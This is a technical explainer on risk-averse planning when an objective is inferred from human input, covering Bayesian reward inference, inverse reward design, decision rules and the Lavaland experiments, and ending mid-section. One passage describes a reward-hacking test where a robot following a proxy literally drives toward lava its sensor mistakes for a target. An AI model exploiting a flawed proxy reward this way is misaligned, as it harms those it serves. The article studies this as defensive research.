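# Risk-averse planning under uncertainty about an objective inferred from human input

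## What does it mean to plan when the objective is uncertain?

Planning, in artificial intelligence and robotics, means choosing actions by predicting their outcomes and evaluating how good those outcomes would be. Textbook planning assumes that the agent is given the objective it should pursue. In practice, people convey what they want indirectly. They write a scoring rule that covers the cases they thought of, demonstrate the task a few times, give an instruction in ordinary language, or say which of two attempts they preferred. Such input usually fits more than one objective, and an agent that accounts for this assigns a probability to each candidate. Risk-averse planning under objective uncertainty is the study of how such an agent should act, and especially how much weight it should give to improbable objectives under which a plan would be disastrous.

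*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a robot built to drive to a target. Its engineer expects it to meet grass and dirt, and writes a reward that favours speed and penalises grass. The reward works in the places the engineer had in mind, but once deployed, the robot comes to lava. Its terrain classifier was never built for lava and gives an arbitrary output, so the reward is arbitrary too, and the robot may drive straight in.

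Caution also has drawbacks, and *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) gives two examples that call for opposite responses. A self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object on the road should treat it as a hazard and slow down or change lanes. An unfamiliar floor pattern poses much less risk to a vacuuming robot, which would be useless if it refused to clean every new rug.

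### Objectives as rewards and as formulas

Most research on the subject models the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. Because transitions involve chance, the same policy can produce different trajectories. The value of a policy is its average total reward over those trajectories.

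Researchers commonly write the reward as weights times features:

r(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖφₖ(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, each feature φ measures something about it, and each weight w sets how much that feature counts. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a test world with four features, shown here with their true weights: distance to the goal (−1), standing on lava (−8), standing next to lava (−2) and a penalty per step (−0.05). Counting only the step penalty, standing on one lava square is as bad as taking 160 extra steps. An agent with the right features but a lava weight of 0 would plan sensible-looking routes through lava.

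Uncertainty about the objective is then uncertainty about the weights. This form also simplifies planning, because a policy's value is the weights multiplied by its average feature totals. An agent can compute those totals once and re-score the policy under every candidate objective with a little arithmetic.

Rewards of this kind score states one at a time, and some everyday requirements do not fit. A robot that sets a table may have to put down the plate before the bowl that stands on it, and a photograph of the finished table does not show the order. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs, is a formal language for requirements over time. It starts from simple statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is in parking lot 2", and joins them with the usual "and", "or" and "not" plus a few operators for time. Three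 of these do most of the work:

- F p, "eventually p": p holds at some moment.
- G p, "always p": p holds at every moment. "Never p" is G ¬p.
- p U q, "p until q": q holds at some moment, and p holds at every moment before it.

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) translates an instruction to visit street 5 and never enter parking lot 2 into F street5 ∧ G ¬lot2. It also nests operators, as in G (street5 → (¬lot2 U house4)), which requires the robot, whenever it is at street 5, to stay out of the parking lot until it reaches house 4. "Until" is stricter here than in casual English, because a robot that visits street 5 and never reaches house 4 violates the formula even if it stays out of the lot forever. A complete trajectory either satisfies a formula or violates it, so a formula can't rate one trajectory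 as slightly worse than another, as a reward can.

### From human input to a posterior

The step from human input to probabilities is Bayes' rule:

P(objective | input) ∝ P(input | objective) × P(objective)

The last term is the prior, the probability of a candidate objective before the person has given any input. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability that a person who wanted this objective would have produced this input. Multiplying the two for each candidate and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the posterior over objectives.

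Nearly all the modelling goes into the likelihood. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula covers many kinds of input. They treat whatever the person did as a choice from a set of options, and assume that better options are exponentially more probable:

P(choice | r) = exp(β · r(choice)) / Σ exp(β · r(option))

The sum runs over all the options, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. At β = 0, the choice carries no information about the reward. In the limit of infinite β, the person never errs, and each choice rules out every reward under which another option is better.

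The simplest case is a comparison between two trajectories. With β = 1, the human's choice has probability 0.73 under a candidate reward that scores the chosen trajectory one point above the other, and 0.27 under a candidate that scores it one point below. If the two candidates were equally probable before the choice, their probabilities after it are 0.73 and 0.27.

For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have shown. Formulas can also be inferred from demonstrations. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) takes its candidate formulas from a template with three parts (what must always hold, what must eventually happen, and in what order). A strict formula that fits the demonstrations gets a higher likelihood than a loose one that also fits. If the teacher put the plates down before the cutlery every time, "plates first" becomes more probable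 relative to "any order", but it isn't certain, because the teacher's order may have been a coincidence.

An instruction has no reward of its own, so the agent scores it by the trajectories that are consistent with it. The agent must also consider what else the person could have said. An order to keep out of the water is consistent with standing still, but, as Jeon and colleagues point out, a person who wanted the robot to stand still would have said that instead. Instructions can also be grammatically ambiguous. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, take the command "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A", which leaves unclear whether the robot must also avoid A on its way to B. Their method keeps both readings, written in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with time limits,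 and gives each a plausibility score. A planner can rescale the scores into probabilities, but they rate each reading only as a parse of the sentence and don't account for what this user tends to want. Schön and colleagues' translator instead picks the most probable answer to each question about the sentence and outputs a single formula, so the planner receives no information about the other readings.

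A proxy reward, the reward function a designer wrote down, is also human input. Inverse reward design (IRD) treats it as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environment they had in mind. The planning problem is the same whichever kind of input produced the posterior over reward functions. For example, the method in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) can start from demonstrations, preferences or a proxy reward.

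Larian and colleagues proved that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the objective uncertain. Feedback gives information only about differences between trajectories that are possible in the environment where the person gives it. For example, if no route in the training building crosses a red tile, no number of comparisons between routes in that building can reveal the weight of red tiles. More generally, if a second environment allows feature differences that the first does not, some wrong reward agrees with all possible feedback from the first but conflicts with feedback from the second. More varied feedback helps. The researchers generated 50 grid worlds with a common true reward and held out 10 of them. When a teacher picked worlds and feedback to cover as many distinct differences as possible, the agent lost nothing in the held-out worlds, while the same amount of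 feedback spread at random left substantial losses. However, the teacher knew the true weights exactly, which real users do not.

A posterior can also be overconfident. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) inferred rewards from five short demonstrations in each of 100 random grid worlds. Their method's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of the squares, while those of a fast method from 2021 contained it in only 52%. Overconfidence is a serious problem for risk-averse planning, which guards against improbable objectives, because an overconfident posterior understates their probability. Most deployed reward learning, including route-finding in Google Maps and driving in heavy traffic, has avoided the issue by keeping only the best-fitting reward. Until recently, full posteriors were practical only in small problems, but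 Bajgar and colleagues have computed approximate ones for two Atari games from raw pixels.

### Why a wrong objective does not average out

Objective uncertainty is about which objective is right, while outcome uncertainty is about what an action will cause. Both involve probabilities of good and bad results, so they can look alike formally, but they behave differently when the agent acts more than once.

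*Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) uses a coin of unknown bias to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. After enough flips, an observer knows the bias almost exactly, but the next flip is still just as random. Uncertainty about the bias is epistemic (a lack of knowledge), while uncertainty about the next flip is aleatoric (chance in the process itself). Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, points out that when an agent runs the same policy many times, the variation between runs averages out, but errors in the model it plans with do not.

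Suppose a robot's shortcut has a one-in-ten chance of breaking a wheel on each trip. Over a thousand trips the robot breaks about a hundred wheels, and its owner can budget for that. Now suppose instead that there is a one-in-ten probability that the owner strongly objects to anything driving over the floor the shortcut crosses. Then either all thousand trips do harm or none do. If each bad trip causes a loss of L, the expected loss per trip is 0.1L in both cases. The standard deviation of the average loss is also the same after one trip, at 0.3L. After a thousand trips, it falls to about 0.01L in the case of the wheels but stays at 0.3L in the case of the owner's objection.

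Some outcome uncertainty is also epistemic. A robot that does not know whether a floor is slippery faces the same all-or-nothing pattern at first, but it can update its estimate when it skids. Driving over the floor does not show whether the owner minds, unless the owner sees it and reacts. Only more human input reduces uncertainty about the objective, so a robot working alone at night cannot reduce it.

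Brown and colleagues treat randomness in outcomes separately from uncertainty about the reward. They first average over chance outcomes to get a plan's value under each candidate reward, then examine how those values vary across the candidates. Earlier risk-averse methods for learning from demonstrations mostly dealt with random transitions and tried to match the demonstrator's own risk tolerance.

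### An invented example: the red tiles

In this invented example, a delivery robot carrying a parcel across a lobby comes to a patch of red tiles unlike any floor in its training. Its posterior includes three candidate objectives. Under objective A (probability 0.6), the tiles are harmless. Under objective B (probability 0.3), driving on them is mildly bad. Under objective C (probability 0.1), driving on them is disastrous, perhaps because they are a fragile mosaic. The robot can cut straight across, drive along the edge of the patch, take a detour, or wait.

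| Plan | A: harmless (0.6) | B: mildly bad (0.3) | C: disastrous (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 4 | −30 |
| Edge | 8 | 7 | −10 |
| Detour | 5 | 5 | −2 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry is a plan's value under one objective, already averaged over chance outcomes, so the only remaining uncertainty is which objective is correct. The detour scores slightly below zero under C because even passing close to the tiles does some harm. Waiting scores 0 in every column because the example measures value relative to waiting. Some of the rules below can give different results if a different reference point is chosen.

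No rule can protect against a reward that the table leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their inference cannot be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reward close to the true one. If the robot's list had stopped at B, even the most cautious planner would have treated the tiles as a nuisance at worst.

Researchers have proposed several rules for choosing a row:

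- Under the most-likely rule (also called MAP, for maximum a posteriori), the robot plans for the single objective with the highest posterior probability.
- Under the expected-value rule, it picks the plan with the highest value averaged over the posterior.
- Under the worst-case rule, or maximin, it picks the plan whose value under its least favourable candidate is highest.
- Under minimax regret, it looks at how far each plan falls short of the best possible plan for each candidate, and picks the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest.
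- Value at risk (VaR) ranks plans by the value they reach or exceed with a chosen probability, such as 90%.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) ranks them by their average value over the worst chosen fraction of the posterior, such as the worst 20%.
- A chance constraint admits only plans that satisfy the true objective with at least a stated probability.

When the candidate objectives are formulas, a plan either satisfies or violates each one, so there are no values to average. In *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, Shah, Li and Shah (2020) observe that there is no single definition of satisfying a probability distribution over formulas. One definition they offer is expected satisfaction, the sum of satisfaction across formulas weighted by their probability.

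The rules give different answers for the table of red tiles. Two planners using different rules could start from the same posterior and the same twelve values, make no arithmetic errors, and still send the robot along different routes.

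## When is it enough to follow the most likely objective or the average one?

The two simplest rules reduce the posterior to a single objective and then plan as if it were correct. Under the most-likely rule, the delivery robot plans for objective A, which has probability 0.6, and takes the shortcut because its value under A is 10. The rule ignores the shortcut's value under B and C, so the robot would still take it if its value under C were −30,000 instead of −30.

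Under the expected-value rule, the robot weights each value by the probability of its objective and adds up the results:

- Shortcut: 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × (−30) = 4.2
- Edge: 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.1 × (−10) = 5.9
- Detour: 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × (−2) = 4.3
- Wait: 0

So the robot drives along the edge of the patch. Compared with the shortcut, the edge scores 2 points lower if the tiles are harmless and 20 points higher if they are a fragile mosaic. The rule that picks this route also amounts to planning for one objective, the average of the candidates.

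### Why the average reward is all the expected-value rule uses

Write μ(π) for the average feature totals of policy π, and P(w) for the posterior probability of the weights w. With a reward made of weights times features, the policy's value under one candidate is

V(π, w) = w · μ(π)

and the average over the posterior is

E[V(π, w)] = Σ P(w) (w · μ(π))

The feature totals depend on the policy and on how the world responds to it, but not on the weights. They therefore come out of the sum:

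E[V(π, w)] = (Σ P(w) w) · μ(π) = w̄ · μ(π)

The right-hand side is the policy's value under a single reward whose weights are the posterior mean, w̄. This equality holds for every policy, so the policy with the highest expected value is also the best policy for the mean reward.

Maximizing expected reward gives the same plan for two posteriors with the same mean, even if one is much wider. Suppose one robot is certain that each red tile carries a penalty of 2 points, while another gives 90% probability to a penalty of 0 and 10% to a penalty of 20. Both plan the same route, although the second robot has ruled out a penalty of 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rejected the expected-value rule for this reason, since it discards the uncertainty that their method was designed to find.

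The result goes back to Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They gave every state its own reward, which is like having one feature per state. Their proof of the equivalence assumes that the world has finitely many states and actions, the agent knows the transition probabilities, and the distribution over rewards stays fixed. It also assumes that rewards are bounded, depend only on the state, and count for less the later they come, and that the policy always takes the same action in the same state.

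Their theorem is about regret, the amount by which a plan falls short of the best plan for the true objective. Expected regret is the average value of the best plan for each objective minus the expected value of the chosen plan. The choice of plan affects only the second term, so maximizing expected value also minimizes expected regret. In the table of red tiles, the best values are 10, 7 and 0, and their average weighted by probability is 8.1. Expected regret is then 2.2 for the edge, 3.8 for the detour, 3.9 for the shortcut and 8.1 for waiting. Ramachandran and Amir stated the theorem for a family of ways to combine losses across starting states, but their proof covers only the case where the losses are added. Another policy can do better if the goal is to minimize the largest loss from any starting state.

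A lemma in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a case where planning for the mean reward is clearly enough. If the lowest achievable expected regret is zero in every environment under consideration, the mean-reward plan is optimal in each of them for every reward that still has posterior probability, even if those rewards differ numerically.

### The case for the most likely objective

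The usual argument for using the most likely reward is that it takes less computation than the mean. Finding the most likely reward is an optimization problem, while estimating the mean takes a representative sample of the whole posterior. Choi and Kim (2011) argued in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the most likely reward is often also the better choice. The mean includes rewards under which the demonstrated behaviour would have been a mistake, and enough of these can make the mean itself contradict the demonstrations.

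In one example, an agent moves along a row of five states. One action moves it right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other takes it straight to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end, so the best policy always tries to move right, and the demonstrations show this in every state. The most likely reward gives this policy, but under the posterior mean reward, an agent at the left end does best to stay there.

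Choi and Kim also compared the most likely reward with the mean reward in grid worlds, using the same prior and likelihood for both. The most likely reward led to a smaller loss of value in seven of eight comparisons, with margins ranging from 0.41 against 0.50 to 0.16 against 2.21. In a simulated car race, a fast expert reached the goal in about 20 steps. The policy from the most likely reward took about 25 steps, and the policy from the mean took 33.

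The theorem guarantees the best average only relative to the posterior, so these results don't contradict it. If the posterior is wrong, the policy with the best average under it may not perform best in practice. In the grid worlds, the likelihood allowed for mistakes, but the demonstrator made none. Errors in sampling the posterior may also have hurt the mean. Ramachandran and Amir used imperfect demonstrators, such as an agent that stopped learning before it reached the optimal policy. There, the mean clearly beat an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell. That algorithm gives a most-likely estimate under ideal conditions, but those conditions didn't hold in the experiment, so the result is only a rough comparison of the two rules.

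*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) reports a similar advantage for the most likely reward on Atari games. The learner received 12 demonstrations and, again, error-free preferences between them, but no game scores. Training on the most likely reward gave higher scores than training on the mean reward in four of five games. With either reward, the agent outscored the best demonstration in all but one game.

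Saving computation is a weaker reason than it used to be for following only the most likely objective. Standard samplers solve a planning problem for every reward they consider, because the likelihood of a demonstration depends on how good the alternatives were. In a video game, solving each problem can take hours or days. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) instead uses comparisons between demonstrations, whose likelihood requires only the total predicted reward of each demonstration. With most of the reward network frozen, this method drew 100,000 posterior samples in five minutes on a laptop. Averaging the samples takes almost no further computation.

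### Where the most likely objective misleads

The most likely objective can still be improbable. Suppose the robot has ten candidate objectives. One has probability 0.19 and treats the tiles as harmless, and the other nine have probability 0.09 each and put the damage at slightly different levels. If the robot follows the most likely objective, it plans for harmless tiles even though the posterior probability of damage is 81%. Ramachandran and Amir note that reward posteriors typically have several peaks, which makes the highest peak less representative of the posterior than the mean.

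The rule also depends on how finely the designer divides the candidates. Suppose the designer splits objective A into three versions that differ only in how much the owner likes blue tiles, which the lobby doesn't have. Each version has probability 0.2, so B is now the most likely objective at 0.3, and the robot switches from the shortcut to the edge, even though its beliefs about red tiles and the expected values haven't changed. When the candidates are formulas, as in setting a table, the rule drops any ordering requirement that appears only in the less probable ones.

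One fix is to act only when a single objective is probable enough. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, compared this approach with minimizing expected cost over all candidate goals. In one study, people steered a robot arm with a joystick to pick up a bite of food, and the robot had to infer which bite they wanted. The threshold method took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the confidence threshold for helping, and it helped only 31% of the time. The expected-cost method could turn the fork and approach the plate straight away, since this was useful for every bite. Users finished faster and with less joystick input using the expected-cost method, and they preferred it for this task, though not for a simpler grasping task. In a gift-wrapping study, it reduced idle time and collisions, but results for total completion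 time were mixed, because a robot that has settled on one goal can use better motion planners.

### Planning with the mean in practice

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, used the posterior mean to make reward functions easier to write. Designers usually look for one reward that works in all their training environments, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. With this method, the designer instead writes a separate proxy reward for each environment. The method treats every proxy as evidence about one shared true reward, using a model adapted from inverse reward design, and the robot plans with the mean of the resulting posterior.

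In the two main user studies, each participant tried both approaches, adjusting sliders until the robot's path matched a target. Thirty people designed rewards for a set of five grid worlds, and 60 people did so for a simulated seven-joint arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Across the two studies, separate design took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. Real designers have no target path to copy, so the time they save may differ.

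Applying similar inference to the jointly designed rewards reduced regret in the grid worlds, but separate design remained significantly better, so the inference alone did not account for its benefit. The advantage of separate design was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With two types per environment, or with all five, the approaches performed about equally. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

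These studies support separate design, but they don't compare the mean with a more cautious rule. Ratner and colleagues acknowledge that planning with the mean ignores uncertainty about the reward. Ignoring that uncertainty probably did little harm in their tests, because the new environments rearranged familiar terrain and objects without introducing an unknown hazard such as lava.

More recent methods still plan with the mean, partly because ordinary training produces it. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. A network that minimizes squared error does best on an ambiguous demonstration by predicting the average of the rewards that could explain it. With enough data, its prediction therefore approaches the posterior mean, although the network never represents the posterior.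 Schwarzer and colleagues proved that planning with this estimate approaches the highest achievable expected return, and extended Ramachandran and Amir's result to continuous worlds.

In one test, a simulated robot arm reached toward the place where an object should go, without picking anything up. A policy trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward, while standard imitation methods made no progress. Most failures happened because the policy explored states that the training data did not cover, where the network sometimes inferred a reward that the policy could exploit. The mean alone doesn't show where this might happen, because a well-supported estimate and a guess can have the same value.

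In some settings, a planner that ignores the width of the posterior does almost as well as one that accounts for it. Bajgar and colleagues compared planners in 100 random grid worlds, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100. With samples from the true posterior, a planner that followed the mean objective scored 75.4, and one that maximized its average over the worst 10% of the posterior scored 75.8. When judged by that worst 10%, they scored 59.9 and 62.1. The researchers drew each square's reward independently from a bell curve, so ruinous squares were very rare.

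### When the mean outweighs a catastrophe

The red tiles are different because one improbable objective, C, accounts for most of the possible harm. The edge has the highest expected value even though it does 10 points of damage under C, and its expected value would stay above the detour's until that damage exceeded 26 points. Lowering the probability of C leads the robot to take even more risk. If A remains twice as probable as B, the robot switches to the shortcut once the probability of C falls below 1 in 61, or about 1.6%.

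This can be reasonable. If −30 correctly measures the damage on the same scale as the benefit of a quick delivery, a small enough chance of it is worth accepting, just as people accept a small risk of a crash when they drive. But an error in either the probability or the size of the disaster makes the mean wrong too. The probability will be wrong if the posterior is overconfident, and designers seldom have good data on how bad a disaster would be.

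In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) accept that planning with the mean reward maximizes expected return, but warn that this may not be enough where safety is critical. They aim for a policy that is very likely to have low regret.

### When the agent can learn more before acting again

Maximizing the mean reward is also no longer equivalent to maximizing expected value if the agent can learn about the objective partway through its plan. Suppose a sign beside the red tiles reveals which objective is correct. A robot that reads it can take the shortcut under A, drive along the edge under B and wait under C, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1. Without the sign, its best plan has an expected value of 5.9. Reading the sign is therefore worthwhile if the delay lowers the robot's expected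 value by less than 2.2 points.

A robot that replaces its posterior with the mean reward would see no value in reading the sign, because it would treat the objective as already known. In the derivation, the feature totals could be factored out of the sum because they did not depend on the weights. Here they do depend on the weights, because the robot's route depends on what it reads. Two posteriors with the same mean can therefore require different plans. A robot that is certain the penalty for each tile is 2 points has no reason to read the sign, but one that is unsure whether the penalty is 0 or 20 may have good reason to.

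Planning to gather information matters less when the information arrives anyway. In the feeding study, the user's joystick movements gradually revealed the goal, so Javdani and colleagues could use an approximation in which the robot never works against the user to gather information.

*Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) describes planning with the mean as a short-sighted approximation of full Bayesian planning. The agent updates its beliefs from experience but does not anticipate those updates when it plans. Anticipating them takes a lot of computation, because the planner must consider every set of beliefs the agent might come to hold. The paper instead adds a bonus to the mean reward for uncertain states and actions, which encourages the agent to try them, whereas risk aversion discourages it. The bonus makes sense if trying something reveals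 its reward and a mistake would be tolerable, but neither condition holds for a delivery robot that crosses the mosaic at night.

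## How does inverse reward design plan cautiously?

Under the mean reward, the delivery robot drives along the edge of the red patch, which is sensible only if the probability of objective C is about 0.1. Inverse reward design (IRD) gives a reason to doubt such numbers. It separates the parts of a written reward that the designer had a chance to check from the parts that nobody checked, and the robot then plans for the worst of the rewards that remain plausible. The inference and the planning are independent steps, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined their inference with a simple worst-case planner, leaving a comparison with other risk-averse planners to future work.

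### Treating the proxy as evidence

On the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell described a company that makes household robots. It fills a warehouse with mock living rooms, and its engineers revise the reward until the robot behaves well there. The final reward is good evidence of what the engineers want in those rooms but poor evidence about anything the rooms did not contain.

IRD turns this into an assumption about designers: they are likely to write a proxy reward to the extent that it produces truly good behaviour in the training environment. Write w* for the true weights, w̃ for the proxy's weights and M̃ for the training environment. A robot that plans with w̃ in M̃ produces trajectories with average feature totals φ̃. The model is then

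P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

This is the choice formula from Jeon and colleagues' later work, with reward functions as the options, each scored by the behaviour it leads to. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z̃(w)

Z̃(w) = ∫ exp(β w · φ̃(v)) dv

Here v ranges over every proxy the designer could have written, and φ̃(v) gives the average feature totals that v would have produced in training.

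Suppose the delivery robot's designer tested it in a building with grey tiles and carpet but no red tiles. To keep the sum small, suppose there were only two proxies. One sends the robot around the carpet, over 10 grey tiles, and the other sends it across, over 2 grey tiles and 4 squares of carpet. The designer wrote the first. If the true weights are −1 for a grey tile and −5 for a square of carpet, the routes are worth −10 and −22, and with β = 0.5 the designer writes the first proxy with probability 0.998. If the weight for carpet is also −1, the routes are worth −10 and −6, and the probability drops to 0.12. So the first proxy is strong evidence that the robot should stay off the carpet.

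Neither route crosses a red tile, so the weight on red tiles is multiplied by zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z̃. The result is 0.998 whether the true penalty is 0 or 1,000. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the red-tile weight is the same as its prior. In the running example, if the three objectives differ only in how they score red tiles and the training building had none, then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are the probabilities the robot started with.

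For the same reason, the number the designer wrote for red tiles doesn't affect what IRD infers if the training building has no red patch. This is true even if the designer foresaw the mosaic and deliberately set a penalty of 50. Hadfield-Menell acknowledged on AXRP that the model leaves out potentially important information, since people tend to choose training environments that show what they care about. A designer who notices a gap can add the missing terrain to the training environment.

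### Approximating the posterior

Computing this posterior exactly is impractical because of Z̃. A designer with different true weights would have rated the alternative proxies differently, so Z̃ depends on w and does not cancel out. Computing it also requires solving a planning problem for each possible proxy v, to find what the robot would have done in training under v, and the number of possible proxies is huge or infinite. Statisticians call such a posterior doubly intractable because the likelihood and the posterior each have an unknown normalizing constant.

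Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first draws a finite sample of proxies, plans with each one in the training environment, and adds up the results. Including the candidate w itself in the sum helped in practice:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w · φ_w) + Σ exp(β w · φᵢ)

Here φ_w and φᵢ are the feature totals from planning with w and with the sampled weights wᵢ. (The published formula omits the first exponential, apparently a misprint.)

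The second approximation replaces the integral over proxies with one over all the trajectories ξ that are possible in the training environment:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w · φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

This reduces IRD to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the inference of a reward from demonstrations. The robot plans with the proxy in the training environment, records the feature totals, and then infers the reward as if a person had given it β demonstrations with those totals. A larger β represents more trust in the designer. No training trajectory contains red tiles, so their weight stays at its prior here too.

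### Planning for the worst sampled reward

A robot that averages over this posterior could still drive into lava, because it values unseen terrain at the prior mean, which may be no lower than the value it gives dirt.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weights w₁, …, wₙ from the posterior and apply the worst-case rule to that set:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of minᵢ wᵢ · φ(ξ)

In the table of red tiles, the lowest values are −30 for the shortcut, −10 for the edge, −2 for the detour and 0 for waiting, so the robot waits. It would still wait if the detour were worth 5,000 under A and B, or if C had a probability of one in a million, as long as C was in the set.

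The probability of a possible reward function affects the robot's plan only by changing how likely that function is to be sampled. Ten draws from the robot's posterior miss C 35% of the time, and the robot then almost always drives along the edge, which is worth at least 7 under A and B. Fifty draws miss C only 0.5% of the time. Drawing more samples therefore makes the robot more cautious, and if the prior is a bell curve, there is no limit to how cautious it can become. The lowest of 10 draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of 100 about 2.5, and the lowest of 1,000 about 3.2. A programmer who increases the sample size to improve accuracy also changes how much risk the robot will accept.

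The second version of the rule takes the minimum separately at each step t of the trajectory:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ · φ(sₜ)

Both versions need all the sampled rewards to share a reference point, such as the value of the starting state.

To see the difference, suppose the lobby also has blue tiles that the robot has never seen, and the robot has drawn two sample reward functions. One gives −10 for a red tile and +12 for a blue one, and the other gives +12 for red and −10 for blue. A route over one tile of each colour totals +2 under both samples, so with the whole-trajectory version the robot takes the route rather than waiting. With the per-step version, each tile counts as −10, so the route totals −20 and the robot waits. The per-step version is more conservative. Its total can never be higher than the whole-trajectory total, because it can use the worst reward from a different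 sample at each step.

The per-step version also worked substantially better than the whole-trajectory version when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared them before their main experiment. They hypothesize that it makes better use of a small set of samples. The whole-trajectory version needs a single sample that penalizes every kind of terrain at once, while the per-step version needs only one penalizing sample for each kind. Suppose red and blue terrain are each disastrous in 10% of the posterior, independently of each other. A set of 20 samples then has an 18% chance of including one that penalizes both colours, but a 77% chance of including at least one that penalizes red and at least one that penalizes blue.

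The per-step version is also easier to compute. It gives each state one pessimistic reward, so the robot can use any ordinary planner. The whole-trajectory minimum doesn't break down into rewards for individual states, so it needs a different method, such as linear programming. But the per-step version can combine objectives that exclude each other. If the owner minds exactly one of the two colours and the robot doesn't know which, it plans as though the owner minded both.

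### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the whole method in Lavaland, a family of grid worlds in which a robot should reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava, and compared robots using IRD with each of the two approximations to a robot that followed the proxy literally.

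In the side-effect version, the robot has a feature for each type of terrain, including lava. The proxy's weight on lava made no difference in training, so IRD leaves the true weight uncertain.

The reward-hacking version has six features, three from each of two sensors. During training, both sensors identify dirt, grass and targets correctly, so a reward based on either sensor leads to the same behaviour. In the test maps, lava registers as grass on the first sensor and as a target on the second. A robot that takes its proxy literally may head for lava that is closer than the real target. The IRD robot considers rewards based on either sensor plausible. In the worst case, lava is worth only as much as grass, so the robot goes to a target that both sensors recognize.

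In both versions, the IRD robot did better than the literal one. However, a ready-made lava feature makes the robot's task easier. A harder version removed the terrain features and instead gave the robot a noisy reading of 50 numbers from each square, with a different distribution for each type of terrain. The designer valued targets at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2, but forgot about lava. One way to turn these values into a proxy was to fit a linear function from the raw readings to the values, using 1,000 examples of the training terrain. The other was to train a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and attach the values to the labels.

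The results with raw readings were about the same as in the simple versions. IRD avoided lava even though no feature represented it, because rewards that happened to penalize lava-like readings fitted the training behaviour as well as the proxy did.

With the classifier, every method did much worse. The classifier had to give lava one of its three labels, and on most maps there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava square a target, which was enough to draw the literal robot to it. IRD also had a harder inference problem, because the training behaviour now depended on labels, which are not a linear function of the readings. It had to find linear rewards that reproduced this behaviour and estimate how uncertain they were. This result is discouraging for practice, since robots commonly use classifiers to identify what is around them.

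Lavaland is also a limited test of planning. The measure counts only contact with lava, so a robot that never left its starting square would have scored perfectly. No human designers took part. The researchers drew the proxies at random in the simple versions and set the values themselves in the harder one. They also modeled a designer's errors as independent, but real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly.

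### A robot that had never seen mud

In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of caution. They took the idea of risk aversion from IRD but replaced the proxy reward with demonstrations. In a simulated village, a person drove a wheeled robot almost entirely on asphalt, in an area with some grass and no mud. The robot then had to reach waypoints in three places where mud lay between it and the goal.

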